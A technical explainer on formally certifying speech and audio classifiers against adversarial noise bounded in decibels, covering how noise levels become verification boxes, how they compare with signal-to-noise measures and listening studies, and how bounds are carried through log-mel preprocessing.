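# Certifying speech recognition and audio classifiers against noise bounded in decibels

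## Speech classifiers, adversarial noise and certificates

A speech classifier is a program, in practice a neural network, that assigns a label to a sound recording, such as the word that someone spoke. A faint, deliberately chosen noise can make the network output a wrong label, even when a listener notices almost no difference. One response is to certify the classifier on a recording, which means proving mathematically that no noise below a stated level, measured in decibels relative to the recording, changes the label. The proof holds for one network, one recording and one set of allowed noises. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presents PROVER as the first program able to certify realistic speech classifiers built on recurrent networks, which read a recording piece by piece in order.

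### Recordings and tasks

A microphone turns changes in air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage at regular intervals. Each measurement is a sample, the list of samples is the waveform, and the number of samples per second is the sampling rate. At 16 kHz, a common rate for speech, one second of sound is a list of 16,000 numbers. A common file format stores each sample as a 16-bit integer between −32,768 and 32,767. The smallest change the format can store is its quantisation step. Noise here is a second list of the same length, added to the waveform sample by sample.

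The simplest task, called keyword spotting, is to choose one word from a fixed list. Phones do this to detect a trigger phrase such as "Hey Google". Warden (2018) explains in *Speech Commands* that keyword spotting differs from full speech recognition because the network has to run continuously on the device, using little power, and most of what the microphone picks up is silence, background noise or unrelated speech. The network computes a score for each word, and the program outputs the word with the highest score.

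A transcription system outputs a whole sentence rather than a choice from a fixed list. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, describe how DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text system of that period, produces one. It cuts the recording into 50 frames per second and computes, for each frame, a probability for every letter, the space and a special blank symbol. A decoder then searches for the phrase that best fits these probabilities. The number of possible phrases grows exponentially with length, so no program can check them one by one, which makes proofs about transcripts much harder than proofs about single words.

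Speaker recognition is the task of determining who is talking. In one version, called "speaker verification", a system compares a caller's voice with a stored sample to check a claimed identity. The certification literature uses "verifier" in a different sense, to mean a program that tries to prove a property of a neural network.

### Adversarial noise

Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech remains the reference case, and Ryou and colleagues adopted its way of measuring noise. Carlini and Wagner worked under conditions that favour an attacker: they knew every parameter of the network and passed the altered files straight to the program, with no loudspeaker or microphone in between. They took the first 100 test recordings of Common Voice, a public collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud, and chose ten wrong phrases at random for each. In every attempt, DeepSpeech output the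 chosen phrase letter for letter, which was the criterion for success.

The noise had a mean relative level of −31 dB, where relative level is the peak level of the noise minus that of the clean recording, both in decibels. A more negative figure means quieter noise. At −31 dB, the largest sample of the noise is about one thirty-fifth the size of the recording's largest sample. Carlini and Wagner liken this to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. The 95% interval was wide, from −15 to −45 dB, and noise at −15 dB is not faint.

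The noise level also depended on the attack's goal. Making DeepSpeech transcribe nothing needed only noise more than 45 dB below the recording, while making it transcribe speech from clips of classical music needed noise at −20 dB on average. A refined version of the main attack lowered the mean from −31 to −38 dB, but it works reliably only against a simpler decoder, which picks the most likely symbol in each frame without comparing whole phrases.

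None of these altered recordings still worked after being played through a loudspeaker and recorded again. Carlini and Wagner expected later research to overcome this limitation, and Ryou and colleagues cite work from 2019 that did so for other attacks.

An attack of this kind gives only an upper bound on the level at which harmful noise first appears. If it succeeds at −31 dB, quieter harmful noise may still exist. A certificate gives a lower bound, so for a given recording and network, that level lies between the loudest certified level and the level of the quietest known successful attack.

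### Why testing is not enough

Testing many noises cannot replace a proof, because tests can cover only a negligible share of the possibilities. If noise can move each sample of a one-second, 16 kHz recording by a single quantisation step, far less than anyone could hear, each sample can go up, go down or stay the same. That gives 3^16,000 altered recordings, a number with more than 7,600 digits.

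Random sampling supports the statistical conclusion that noise drawn in the same way rarely changes the label, but adversarial noise is not a typical draw. When Carlini and Wagner added a little random noise to their altered recordings, the false transcription disappeared, even when the noise was weak enough that ordinary recordings were still transcribed correctly. This suggests that harmful noises of this kind occupy small pockets of the allowed set, where random draws seldom land.

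Attacks make better tests because they search for failures, but an unsuccessful attack proves only that one search found none. A better search may later find one. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) therefore distinguishes "empirical" robustness, which is resistance to particular attacks, from certified robustness, which requires a proof. In *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for audio. They write that tests with recorded noise, echo or crafted attacks can motivate work on robustness but do not certify that the prediction stays the same under every disturbance in a given neighbourhood.

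### The definition of a certificate

Let *x* be a recording, *t* its true label, and *S(x)* the perturbation region, meaning the set of all altered recordings that the certificate is to cover. Write *f_i(x′)* for the score that the network gives to label *i* on an altered recording *x′*. A certificate for *x* is a proof that

*f_t(x′) − f_i(x′) > 0* for every *x′* in *S(x)* and every label *i* other than *t*.

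The true label's score must exceed every other label's score throughout the region, which gives nine inequalities for ten labels and 34 for 35 labels. For each inequality, a verifier can find the minimum over the region of the true label's score minus the other label's score, and check that it is positive. Most practical verifiers instead compute a provable lower bound on this minimum, which is enough if the bound is positive.

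Some definitions of robustness require only that the label stay the same, whether or not it was correct to begin with. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) uses this kind of definition. For correctly classified recordings, it is equivalent to a definition that also requires the label to be correct. For misclassified recordings, it allows a certificate that the network will keep making the same mistake, which is of little use.

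### Sound, complete, and failed proofs

A counterexample is an altered recording that lies inside the region but that the network labels differently from the original. A verifier is *sound* if it never certifies a recording that has a counterexample. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it settles every case with either a proof or a counterexample. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, describes soundness as the absence of missed violations and completeness as the absence of false alarms.

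Soundness makes a certificate worth having, but it is easy to achieve on its own. A program that refused to certify anything would be sound; Murray calls such a certifier vacuous. Completeness is computationally hard. As De Palma notes, the exact problem is NP-complete even for networks made of simple piecewise-linear units, and in the worst case the running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) presents a complete verifier but notes that, under a time limit, such a verifier resolves only some of its cases, just as an incomplete one does.

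PROVER is incomplete because it replaces the network's curved functions with simpler shapes that enclose them, so the set of outputs it analyzes is larger than the set the network can produce. A proof can therefore fail either because a counterexample exists or because the bounds are too loose to show that the label is safe throughout the region. A small worked example from Ryou and colleagues shows the second case. For a toy network with two outputs, their first set of bounds proved only that the correct output exceeds the other by at least −0.11, which is too weak to rule out a wrong label. A more careful choice of bounds on the same network and inputs raised the figure to 0.01, which proved that the label was safe.

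Loose bounds are common in practice. De Palma reports that networks trained on adversarial examples are good at resisting the attacks used in training, but verifiers fail to certify them in reasonable time. If a result is "40% certified", the other 60% are undecided rather than vulnerable, unless someone produces counterexamples for them.

Most verifiers assume that the network computes with exact real numbers, but hardware rounds after every step. Murray examined how this affects the certificates issued by a formally verified certifier for image classifiers. On three ordinarily trained networks, a search at the usual noise levels found no test image whose certificate was false because of rounding. He then altered the weights of one network to magnify the rounding errors while leaving its accuracy and certificates almost unchanged. The certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images, 24 of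 them falsely. Rounding is therefore a concern mainly when someone hostile may have supplied the weights.

### Guarantees with a stated confidence

PROVER is meant to give a deterministic worst-case proof. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of a recording and takes the majority result, so its guarantee is probabilistic. Park and colleagues use 10,000 noisy copies per clip and allow a failure rate of 0.001, so each guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

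The 0.1% is the chance of an unlucky draw of random copies during certification, which could make the majority look more solid than it is and produce a false certificate. It is not the chance that an attacker succeeds. If the draw was not unlucky, the guarantee covers every noise in the region, including the worst. Park and colleagues test 5,074 speech clips, so this failure rate implies at most about five expected false certificates in a full run. The method is therefore not strictly sound, and *NLP Verification* (2024), which covers certification for text, describes probabilistic verifiers in general the same way. For most uses, this matters less than which noises the region contains.

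### Counting certificates

Papers usually report a certified fraction, the share of tested recordings for which the proof succeeds. This figure depends on which recordings are in the denominator. Ryou and colleagues drop every recording the network already gets wrong and test the first 100 that remain. Park and colleagues divide by all test clips and count a clip only if it is both correct and certified. The network that Ryou and colleagues trained to recognise single words is 80% accurate, so a certified fraction of 50% by their method would be roughly 40% by Park and colleagues' method.

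### The two datasets

The Free Spoken Digit Dataset is a small open collection of people saying the digits zero to nine in English. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Free Spoken Digit Dataset (FSDD)*, an index page for the project, the recordings are sampled at 8 kHz and have almost no silence at either end, and the collection grows as people contribute. Its size therefore depends on the version. The catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists 2,500 recordings by five speakers, with 50 of each digit per speaker, while Ryou and colleagues used recordings from six speakers. With so few speakers, results on this dataset are better evidence about a verifier than about speech recognition in general.

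Google's Speech Commands is far bigger. The second version, which Warden describes, has 105,829 recordings of 35 words by 2,618 speakers. Each recording is at most one second long, in 16-bit samples at 16 kHz. Volunteers recorded themselves on phones and laptops wherever they were, so the clips contain some ordinary background noise. The words include the ten digits, commands such as "stop" and "left", and fillers such as "tree", chosen because it sounds like a target word.

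Ryou and colleagues keep all 35 words in the dataset as separate labels, while Park and colleagues use the 12 classes from the test Warden proposed: ten command words, one class for any other word and one for silence. With 12 classes there are fewer wrong labels to rule out, so certified fractions from the two set-ups are not directly comparable.

Both set-ups use short clips already cut around the word. Warden's baseline network reached 88.2% accuracy on such clips, but matched 49.0% of the words in a ten-minute continuous stream, where nothing marks the beginning of a word.

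## Defining the allowed noise in decibels

A certificate requires an exactly defined perturbation region. Ryou and colleagues define theirs by the relative level, a measure they adopted from Carlini and Wagner. For a given recording, this level determines the region.

### From decibels to a box

Write *x_1, …, x_T* for the samples of the recording and *δ_1, …, δ_T* for the noise added to them. Ryou and colleagues define the level of any such list as

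*dB(x) = max over i of 20·log₁₀|x_i|*

and the relative level of the noise as

*D = dB(δ) − dB(x).*

The logarithm increases with its argument, so the maximum occurs at the sample with the largest absolute value, and *dB(x)* is 20·log₁₀ of that peak value. Subtracting two logarithms gives the logarithm of a ratio, so *D* is 20·log₁₀ of the ratio of the noise's peak to the recording's peak. A change of 20 dB is a factor of ten in amplitude, and 6 dB is roughly a factor of two.

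Carlini and Wagner's formula omits the absolute-value bars, presumably by oversight, since roughly half the samples in a waveform are negative and a negative number has no real logarithm. Using only the positive samples would sometimes give the wrong peak. For example, if a recording ranges from −20,000 to 10,000, its peak is 20,000, but its largest positive sample is 10,000, which would put its level 6 dB too low.

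Now suppose that the noise may have a relative level of at most *D*. Solving for the noise's peak gives an upper limit, the amplitude bound:

*ε = peak × 10^(D/20)*

where "peak" is the peak of the clean recording. The peak of the noise is at most ε exactly when every one of its samples lies between −ε and ε. The perturbation region is therefore

*S(x) = all x′ with x_i − ε ≤ x′_i ≤ x_i + ε for every i.*

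Each sample can vary within its own interval independently of the others. The region is therefore a square for a recording of two samples, a cube for three, and a *T*-dimensional box for *T* samples, centred on the clean recording. Ryou and colleagues describe their region using the L∞ norm, which is the peak of the noise. A box suits a verifier because it is just a lower and an upper bound on each input.

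Ryou and colleagues use ε for both the half-width of these intervals and the level in decibels, written here as *D*. When *D* stays at −80 dB across a test set, the half-width ε varies between recordings because their peaks differ. *D* also has no units, so it is the same whether a program stores samples as integers up to 32,767 or as fractions between −1 and 1, while ε has to be converted along with the samples.

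The box for a lower noise level lies inside the box for a higher one, so a proof at −70 dB also holds for all noise at −80 dB or below.

### The same levels in quantisation steps

The size of these noises is easier to see in quantisation steps than in decibels. In a 16-bit file the quantisation step is 1, so ε is the number of steps. For the loudest possible recording, which has a peak of 32,767, the bound at −80 dB is 32,767 × 10^(−4), or about 3.3 steps. The table gives ε for that peak and two lower ones, with the mean level of Carlini and Wagner's attack in the top row for comparison.

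| Relative level *D* | ε, peak 32,767 | ε, peak 8,192 | ε, peak 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −31 dB | 920 | 230 | 28 |
| −70 dB | 10.4 | 2.6 | 0.32 |
| −80 dB | 3.3 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| −90 dB | 1.04 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| −100 dB | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.010 |
| −110 dB | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.003 |

For a 16-bit recording that peaks at full scale, a bound of −80 dB lets each sample change by up to three steps in either direction, which gives it seven possible values. At −90 dB, each sample can change by at most one step. Below about −90.3 dB, ε is smaller than one step, so the box contains no 16-bit file except the original. If an attacker has to deliver a 16-bit file, running the network once on the original is then enough to show whether an attack can succeed, and no proof is needed.

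The box contains no altered files once *D* falls below −20·log₁₀(peak), so quieter recordings reach this limit at a higher *D*. The limit is −78.3 dB for a peak of 8,192 and −60 dB for a peak of 1,000. Ryou and colleagues tested spoken digits at levels between −90 and −70 dB, and the limits for fairly loud recordings fall in the same range. A certificate at −80 dB may therefore cover an enormous number of altered files or none, depending on how loudly the speaker was recorded.

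A bound below one step can still be meaningful. Software often converts samples to floating-point numbers before passing them to the network, and an attacker with access at that point can add fractions of a step. The certificate covers these changes, though an attacker with that much access to the device probably has easier ways to change its output.

A bound below one step also doesn't cover noise of the same size that enters before the converter. If the microphone's voltage corresponds to 10.4 steps, the converter stores 10. Analogue noise worth 0.3 steps raises the voltage to 10.7, and the converter stores 11. The stored sample has moved by a full step, outside a box with ε = 0.33, although the noise was smaller than ε. Rounding to 16 bits already introduces an error of up to half a step in every sample, which is more than this box allows.

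The box can also extend past the values a file can hold. For example, a sample of 32,767 is already at the maximum, so it cannot go up by three. Carlini and Wagner clipped altered samples to the permitted range in their attack. A certificate over the full box covers slightly more than necessary, which at worst makes the proof a little harder.

### Energy and the signal-to-noise ratio

Work on randomised smoothing measures noise by its total energy instead of its peak. The quantity is the Euclidean length of the list of samples, *‖x‖* = √(x_1² + … + x_T²), and the region consists of all recordings *x + δ* with *‖δ‖ ≤ R*. This is a ball of radius *R* around the clean recording. To make the radius comparable between recordings, Park and colleagues convert it to a signal-to-noise ratio:

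*SNR = 20·log₁₀(‖x‖ / R).*

As noise gets quieter, SNR rises and *D* falls. *D* compares peaks while SNR compares energies, so converting between them requires the crest factor as well as a change of sign. The crest factor is the ratio of a recording's peak to its root-mean-square (RMS) value, *‖x‖/√T*.

Of all the noises in the box, those with the most energy move every sample by the full ε, up or down. Such a noise has length *ε√T*, and its SNR is

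*20·log₁₀(‖x‖ / (ε√T)) = 20·log₁₀(RMS / ε) = 20·log₁₀(peak / ε) − 20·log₁₀(peak / RMS).*

The term 20·log₁₀(peak / ε) equals −*D*, and the term subtracted from it is the crest factor in decibels. So

*lowest SNR in the box = −D − crest factor.*

A pure tone has a crest factor of √2, or 3 dB, so at *D* = −80 dB the worst noise in the box has an SNR of 77 dB. If a recording's peak is ten times its RMS value, the crest factor is 20 dB and the worst SNR is 60 dB. Silence raises the crest factor because it lowers the RMS value without changing the peak. Padding a half-second word with half a second of zeros adds 3 dB to the crest factor. Two clips of the same word, with the same peak and the same *D*, can therefore have different worst SNRs because one was trimmed more tightly.

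Noise at the corners of the box is an extreme case. If each noise sample is drawn uniformly at random between −ε and ε, the SNR is typically about 4.8 dB higher.

A ball of radius *R* contains the box only if it reaches the corners, which requires *R ≥ ε√T*, and it fits inside the box only if *R ≤ ε*. For a one-second clip at 16 kHz, √T is about 126, so these two limits on *R* differ by 42 dB. The spoken digits in Ryou and colleagues' tests are roughly 3,000 samples long, judging from their average number of frames, so for them the difference is about 35 dB.

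A certificate of one kind can be converted into the other, but the converted certificate covers much less noise. A proof for a ball of radius *R* also covers a box with ε = *R/√T*, and a proof for a box also covers a ball of radius ε. When the ball's radius is between ε and ε*√T*, each region contains noises that the other lacks. The smallest ball that contains the box also allows a click 126 times as large as ε in a single sample. The largest ball that fits inside the box excludes nearly all steady hiss at amplitude ε. The better shape depends on the noise one expects.

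A certified radius is hard to interpret alone. With the same smoothing noise, Park and colleagues obtained a median certified radius of 0.007996 on both Speech Commands and ESC-50, a collection of environmental sounds, but the median SNRs were 83.98 and 90.97 dB respectively. They had scaled all clips to a common RMS value, so the 7 dB difference comes from clip length. The five-second environmental clips have five times as many samples as the one-second speech clips, and therefore five times the energy.

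Under the conversion, a ball at 84 dB for the speech clips contains a box at *D* = −84 dB minus the crest factor. If the crest factor were 20 dB, for example, *D* would be −104 dB. Smoothing certificates reported as SNRs can therefore look closer to certificates reported as relative levels than they are. Normalisation complicates the comparison further, as does any change of volume after the noise is added.

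### Quiet passages

The loudest instant of the recording determines ε, and the same ε applies throughout. Speech varies greatly in level between stressed vowels, soft consonants and pauses, so noise that is faint next to the peak may be louder than the recording a tenth of a second later.

In a recording with a peak of 32,767, noise at −31 dB can reach 920 steps at any moment. If the background during a pause swings by only 50 steps, the noise there can be 18 times as large as the signal, or 25 dB above it, even though the relative level is still −31 dB. At −80 dB, where ε is 3.3 steps, the problem mostly disappears, because few real recordings are that quiet even in a pause. It remains where software has padded a clip with zeros, since any noise exceeds a signal of zero.

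Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, split each Speech Commands clip into a vocal part, the continuous stretch holding about 95% of the energy, and a background part, which is everything else. In each part, they compared average absolute values as well as peaks. In the vocal part, the adversarial noise was well below −32 dB on both measures for almost every clip. In the background part, the peak values were still acceptable, but the average values exceeded −32 dB for a large majority of clips and −20 dB for about half.

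*On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples* takes its figure of −32 dB from earlier papers on speech attacks, which, according to the paper, treated anything below it as acceptable. In one of the sound samples that accompany the paper, the noise is at exactly −32 dB by the usual peak measure but at −7 dB by the measure the paper proposes.

One remedy is to compute the SNR over short stretches of the recording and average the results, which is called segmental SNR. *Dompteur* (2021), which describes a defence intended to force attackers to use audible noise, uses it as a proxy for perceived quality. A verifier could also handle quiet passages more directly by giving each sample its own ε_i, larger in loud passages and smaller in pauses, because the intervals that define a box can have different widths. The region would still be a list of lower and upper bounds, but a report could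 no longer describe it with a single number.

### Relative level and loudness

Even a measure that follows the recording from moment to moment does not determine how loud the noise will be. *D* compares two lists of numbers, and the sound pressure they produce depends on the volume setting. Sound pressure level, by contrast, is an absolute scale on which 0 dB corresponds to 20 micropascals, close to the faintest tone that a healthy young ear can detect.

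If a loudspeaker plays speech with peaks at 75 dB sound pressure level, noise at *D* = −80 dB peaks at −5 dB, and a listener would be unlikely to hear it even in a silent room. Noise at *D* = −31 dB peaks at 44 dB. Carlini and Wagner compare it to the background noise of a quiet room, which people can hear when the talking stops. Turning the playback up by 30 dB leaves *D* unchanged, but the noise at *D* = −80 dB then peaks at 25 dB, which could be audible in a pause.

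How audible noise of a given level is also depends on the sounds around it. A loud sound hides quieter sounds close to it in frequency and, to some extent, those just before or after it. MP3 compression relies on this effect, called auditory masking, to place errors where the music covers them. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) uses a model of human hearing to keep an attacker's noise below the threshold of perception. Such a model computes a separate limit for each moment and frequency band, depending on how much sound the recording has there. Noise hidden under the vowels can therefore have the same *D* as a clearly audible hiss between words.

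Carlini and Wagner acknowledged that their measure "may not be a perfect measure of distortion", but argued that a sufficiently small perturbation will be imperceptible anyway. A low enough *D* does guarantee inaudibility at ordinary playback volumes, but noise with a much higher *D* can also go unnoticed when the speech masks it.

*D* can make audible noise look stealthy, which is a danger for someone publishing an attack. It is not a danger for someone publishing a certificate, because covering some audible noise only makes the proof stronger than it had to be. The danger for a certificate is leaving out noise that listeners can't hear. If a box at −80 dB excludes louder noises that speech would mask, an attacker can use those noises without a listener noticing and without contradicting the certificate.

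### What listeners hear

Listening studies show how far the usual noise levels are from inaudible, but the results depend heavily on what listeners are asked, which varies a good deal between studies.

Vadillo and Santana ran the most direct test of *D*. They attacked a keyword-spotting network with universal noise, meaning one fixed noise for each word, designed to fool the network on any recording of that word. Averaged over the words, its relative level was between −40 and −48 dB, well below the −32 dB convention. The noise changed the network's answer on 41% to 81% of new recordings, depending on the word.

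Eighteen people each first heard 12 clips, some clean and some altered. They named the word in each clip and rated how natural it sounded from 1 to 5. The altered clips were as easy to understand as the clean ones. Of the 216 answers, 13 were wrong, and only 4 of those were for altered clips. But the altered clips sounded less natural, with 33% of them rated 4 or 5, compared with 65.5% of the clean ones.

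Each person then did six trials of an ABX test. In each trial, the listener hears a clean and an altered version of a clip, then one of the two again, and has to say which it was. Listeners were right in 97.2% of trials for recordings with a low average level, 91.7% for those with a medium level, and 55.6% for loud ones. The last figure is not significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

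Vadillo and Santana conclude that the usual measures are not a reliable guide to perception, and the results show that an average below −40 dB does not guarantee that noise is inaudible. The pattern across loud and quiet recordings is weaker evidence against *D* than it appears, because a universal noise has a fixed size and so gives a higher *D* when added to a quiet recording than to a loud one. This difference in *D* may explain some of the difference in detection. The result for loud recordings is also imprecise. It comes from 36 trials by six people and has a 95% confidence interval from 38% to 72%, which is compatible with people detecting the noise fairly often.

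A larger version of the experiment, with 36 participants, led to the same conclusion. In the University of the Basque Country's *Seeking a way of preventing audio models for AI machine learning* (2021), Vadillo says that listeners may detect a perturbation that is undetectable according to the measures. He considers finding a general mathematical measure of audibility an open problem.

The choice of universal noise also limits what the experiment shows about certificates, which concern the worst noise for a single recording. Vadillo and Santana chose universal noise because noise tailored to one recording had seemed to them "undoubtedly imperceptible" in early trials. This was an informal judgement rather than a measurement, but it suggests that single-word classifiers can fail at noise levels no one would hear.

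Other studies put the threshold of audibility at similar levels. *WaveGuard* (2021), a paper on detecting altered recordings, describes a maximum change of 500 per sample as "fairly perceptible". On the 16-bit scale, that is −24 dB for a recording with a peak of 8,192 and −36 dB for one at full peak, which would pass the −32 dB convention.

People who are asked only to recognise a word give much more favourable results. For *SirenAttack* (2019), participants recruited online listened to 20 clean and 20 altered clips from Speech Commands. They identified 93.5% of the clean clips and 92.0% of the altered ones, and nobody heard the word that the attacker wanted the network to output. About half the participants still noticed noise in the altered clips (38.5% found them a little noisy and 10.5% found them noisy), although the paper takes the recognition results as a sign of stealth. Recognising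 a word tests only whether the noise destroys the speech, and much quieter noise can still be obvious.

Masking does not guarantee inaudibility either. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin and colleagues (2019) designed noise to survive room acoustics and limited it with a masking model. Of the evaluators, 83% said they heard noise in the masked version, compared with 6% for clean audio and 100% for a version without the masking limit. When evaluators compared a masked version with the clean original, they judged the two different 71% of the time. Masking helped, but making the attack survive a room made the noise audible again. Vadillo and Santana similarly report that listeners rated audio with Schönherr and colleagues' masked noise considerably lower in quality than the clean audio.

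Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) later came closer to hiding the noise completely. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, they attacked networks that remove background noise from speech. They lowered every masking limit by at least 12 dB because listeners had detected masked noise in earlier work, and they also modelled masking by sounds just before and after the noise. Their listeners were 15 audio and multimedia researchers, a more demanding audience than the public, who each made 12 ABX comparisons of five-second clips.

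The average score was 59%, which was not significantly different from guessing in their test. They note that the difference might have been significant under a less cautious statistical method, and that scores varied considerably between people and clips. The noise still reduced the networks' output to gibberish. To make the attack work through simulated room acoustics, they relaxed the limits to 6 dB below the usual masking thresholds, and slight crackling became audible.

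Noise-removal networks are not classifiers, so these results do not show what it takes to change a word label. They do show that trained listeners can miss noise that harms a speech network, even when no fixed cap limits its peak. In their review of earlier user studies, Schwarzer and colleagues add that simple caps on size appear to be enough to hide easier attacks, such as making a network mistake one word for any other, while forcing a whole chosen sentence tends to require masking. Existing certificates for single words address the easier kind of attack, so a peak-based region is a more reasonable choice for them than for transcripts.

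## Carrying the bounds through the audio preprocessing

The perturbation region is a box around the samples of the waveform, but the networks that Ryou and colleagues certify take log-mel features as input. These are logarithms of the sound energy in a set of frequency bands, computed for each short stretch of the recording. A verifier therefore has to work out which features the recordings in the box can produce before it can analyze the network. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), an early version of Ryou and colleagues' paper in which PROVER is called R2, explains that certifying speech classifiers required custom bounds for this preprocessing.

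### From samples to log-mel features

The settings vary between systems. Those below are common for speech sampled at 16 kHz.

*Framing* cuts the waveform into short, overlapping pieces called frames. A frame typically lasts 25 ms, or 400 samples, and a new one starts every 10 ms, so most samples belong to two or three frames. Speech changes little in 25 ms, so a single set of frequencies describes each frame fairly well.

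*Pre-emphasis* subtracts a fixed share of the previous sample from each sample, for example *x_i − 0.97·x_(i−1)*. This weakens the low frequencies, which otherwise dominate speech.

*Windowing* multiplies the samples of a frame by weights that fall towards both ends, because an abrupt cut would add frequencies that the sound does not contain. The Hamming window, a popular choice, has weights of 0.08 at the ends and 1 in the middle.

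The *Fourier transform* describes the frame as a sum of waves at evenly spaced frequencies, called bins. With 400 samples at 16 kHz, the bins are 40 Hz apart. If *y_n* are the *N* samples of the frame after pre-emphasis and *w_n* are the window weights, the transform gives two numbers for bin *k*:

*real part = Σ w_n·y_n·cos(2πkn/N)*

*imaginary part = −Σ w_n·y_n·sin(2πkn/N)*

Together they encode how strong the wave is and where in its cycle it starts.

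Squaring the two parts and adding the squares gives the energy in the bin. This discards the wave's phase, which matters little for recognising a word.

Each *mel filter* combines neighbouring bins into a band by taking a weighted sum of their energies, with weights that rise to a peak and fall again. The mel scale roughly follows human hearing, so the bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. On a common version of the scale, with 40 filters between 0 and 8 kHz, the lowest filter covers two bins and the highest covers 25.

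Finally, the *logarithm* compresses the range of energies. Doubling the energy in a band adds the same amount to the feature whether the band was loud or quiet.

### Four stages instead of seven steps

Most of these steps are weighted sums with fixed weights, which means that each is a multiplication by a matrix. Consecutive matrices can be multiplied together in advance, and Ryou and colleagues use this to regroup the pipeline into four stages:

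1. *a = M₁x* (matrix)
2. *b = a²*, for each entry separately (square)
3. *c = M₂b* (matrix)
4. *z = ln c*, for each entry separately (logarithm)

The matrix *M₁* combines the framing, the pre-emphasis, the window and the Fourier transform. Its output *a* contains the real and imaginary parts of every bin in every frame. The matrix *M₂* adds the squared real and imaginary parts for each bin and applies the mel filters. Only the square and the logarithm are non-linear, and both act on one number at a time, so the verifier needs bounds for just two simple curves.

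### Why the matrix stages lose nothing

Each entry of *a* is a weighted sum of samples, *Σ m_j·x_j*. If every sample can move by up to ε, the sum rises most when each noise sample has size ε and the same sign as its weight. The exact range is therefore

*clean value ± ε·Σ|m_j|.*

This range cannot be narrowed, because a noise inside the box reaches each end of it.

The verifier keeps the formula for each entry as well as its range. The linear bounds on a curve are two lines, one below and one above, with a gap between them, while a weighted sum is its own lower and upper linear bound, so there is no gap.

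Keeping the formulas matters because the entries share samples. Suppose one entry is *x₁ + x₂* and another is *x₁ − x₂*. Each can rise by 2ε, but not both at once, because *x₂* would have to go up for the first and down for the second. Two separate intervals would allow this impossible combination. The same problem occurs on a larger scale in a recording, where neighbouring frames overlap and every bin in a frame depends on the same samples.

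Combining the matrices before computing any range also helps. Take two consecutive outputs of the pre-emphasis step, *x₁ − 0.97·x₀* and *x₂ − 0.97·x₁*. Each can change by up to 1.97ε, so a verifier that stored only these two ranges would bound the change in the sum of the outputs by 3.94ε. But the sum is *x₂ + 0.03·x₁ − 0.97·x₀*, which can change by at most 2ε because the two *x₁* terms nearly cancel. The separate ranges miss this cancellation because they don't record that both outputs depend on *x₁*.

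The bounds after the second matrix are exact in the same sense, given the bounds on the squares. All the matrix's entries are zero or positive, so a band's energy is smallest when every square in it takes its lower bound.

### Bounding the square

Suppose that *x*, which from here on is a single number, is an entry of *a* and lies between *l* and *u*. The curve *x²* bends upwards, so a straight line between two of its points lies above it, and a tangent lies below it.

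The upper bound is the chord, which joins the points of the curve at *l* and *u*. Its slope is *(u² − l²)/(u − l) = l + u*, which gives

*x² ≤ (l + u)·x − l·u.*

The line minus the curve equals *(x − l)(u − x)*, and neither factor is negative between *l* and *u*.

For the lower bound, take the tangent at some point *p*:

*x² ≥ 2p·x − p².*

The curve *x²* minus its tangent at *p* is *(x − p)²*, which is never negative, so any *p* gives a sound bound. The midpoint *m = (l + u)/2* minimizes the area between the tangent and the chord. The tangent at *m* has the same slope as the chord, *l + u*, so the two lines are parallel, with a vertical distance of *((u − l)/2)²* between them.

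On the interval from 2 to 3, *x²* has the upper bound *5x − 6* and the lower bound *5x − 6.25*, which are 0.25 apart everywhere. Plain interval arithmetic, which keeps only the smallest and largest possible values, would bound *x²* between 4 and 9, a range of width 5.

Linear bounds help when a later step combines *x²* with something else that depends on *x*. For *x² − 5x*, the *5x* in the linear bounds cancels the *−5x*, leaving a range from −6.25 to −6, which is exact here. With intervals, *x²* lies in [4, 9] and *5x* lies in [10, 15], so the computed range is −11 to −1.

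The lines are looser than the interval at some points. At *x = 2* the lower line has the value 3.75, while the interval gives the correct minimum of 4. A verifier can keep both kinds of bound and use whichever is tighter at a given point.

### Keeping the square positive

This small loss at the lower end becomes serious when the interval is wide compared with its distance from zero. On [1, 5] the midpoint tangent is *6x − 9*, which is −3 at *x = 1*. The next stage takes a logarithm, which is undefined for negative numbers, so it cannot use this bound. Ryou and colleagues use a small threshold, δ = 0.00001, to keep the squared value positive.

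Such a threshold has to keep the lower line above zero so that the logarithm receives a positive number. The tangent at *p* has the value *p·(2l − p)* at the lower end of a positive interval. This is positive only if *p* is below *2l*, and the midpoint satisfies that condition only if *u* is less than three times *l*. Otherwise the touching point has to move towards zero, for example to *2l − δ*. On [1, 5] this gives a line very close to *4x − 4* but just above zero at *x = 1*. The lower line is then no longer parallel to the chord, and the area between them is larger, but the bound is still sound. For an interval of negative numbers, the construction is the mirror image.

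### Bounding the logarithm

The logarithm bends downwards, so the roles of the lines swap. The chord now lies below the curve and a tangent lies above it. For a band energy *y* between *l* and *u*, both positive, the bounds are

*ln y ≥ ln l + (y − l)·(ln u − ln l)/(u − l)*

*ln y ≤ ln m + (y − m)/m*, where *m = (l + u)/2*.

The upper bound follows from the inequality *ln r ≤ r − 1*, with *r = y/m*.

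To continue the example, suppose the energy *y* is the square of the number between 2 and 3, so it lies between 4 and 9. The chord is approximately *0.162y + 0.738*, and the tangent at the midpoint, 6.5, is approximately *0.154y + 0.872*. The two lines are 0.101 apart at *y = 4* and 0.059 apart at *y = 9*. Plain intervals would give a range of width 0.81, from ln 4 to ln 9.

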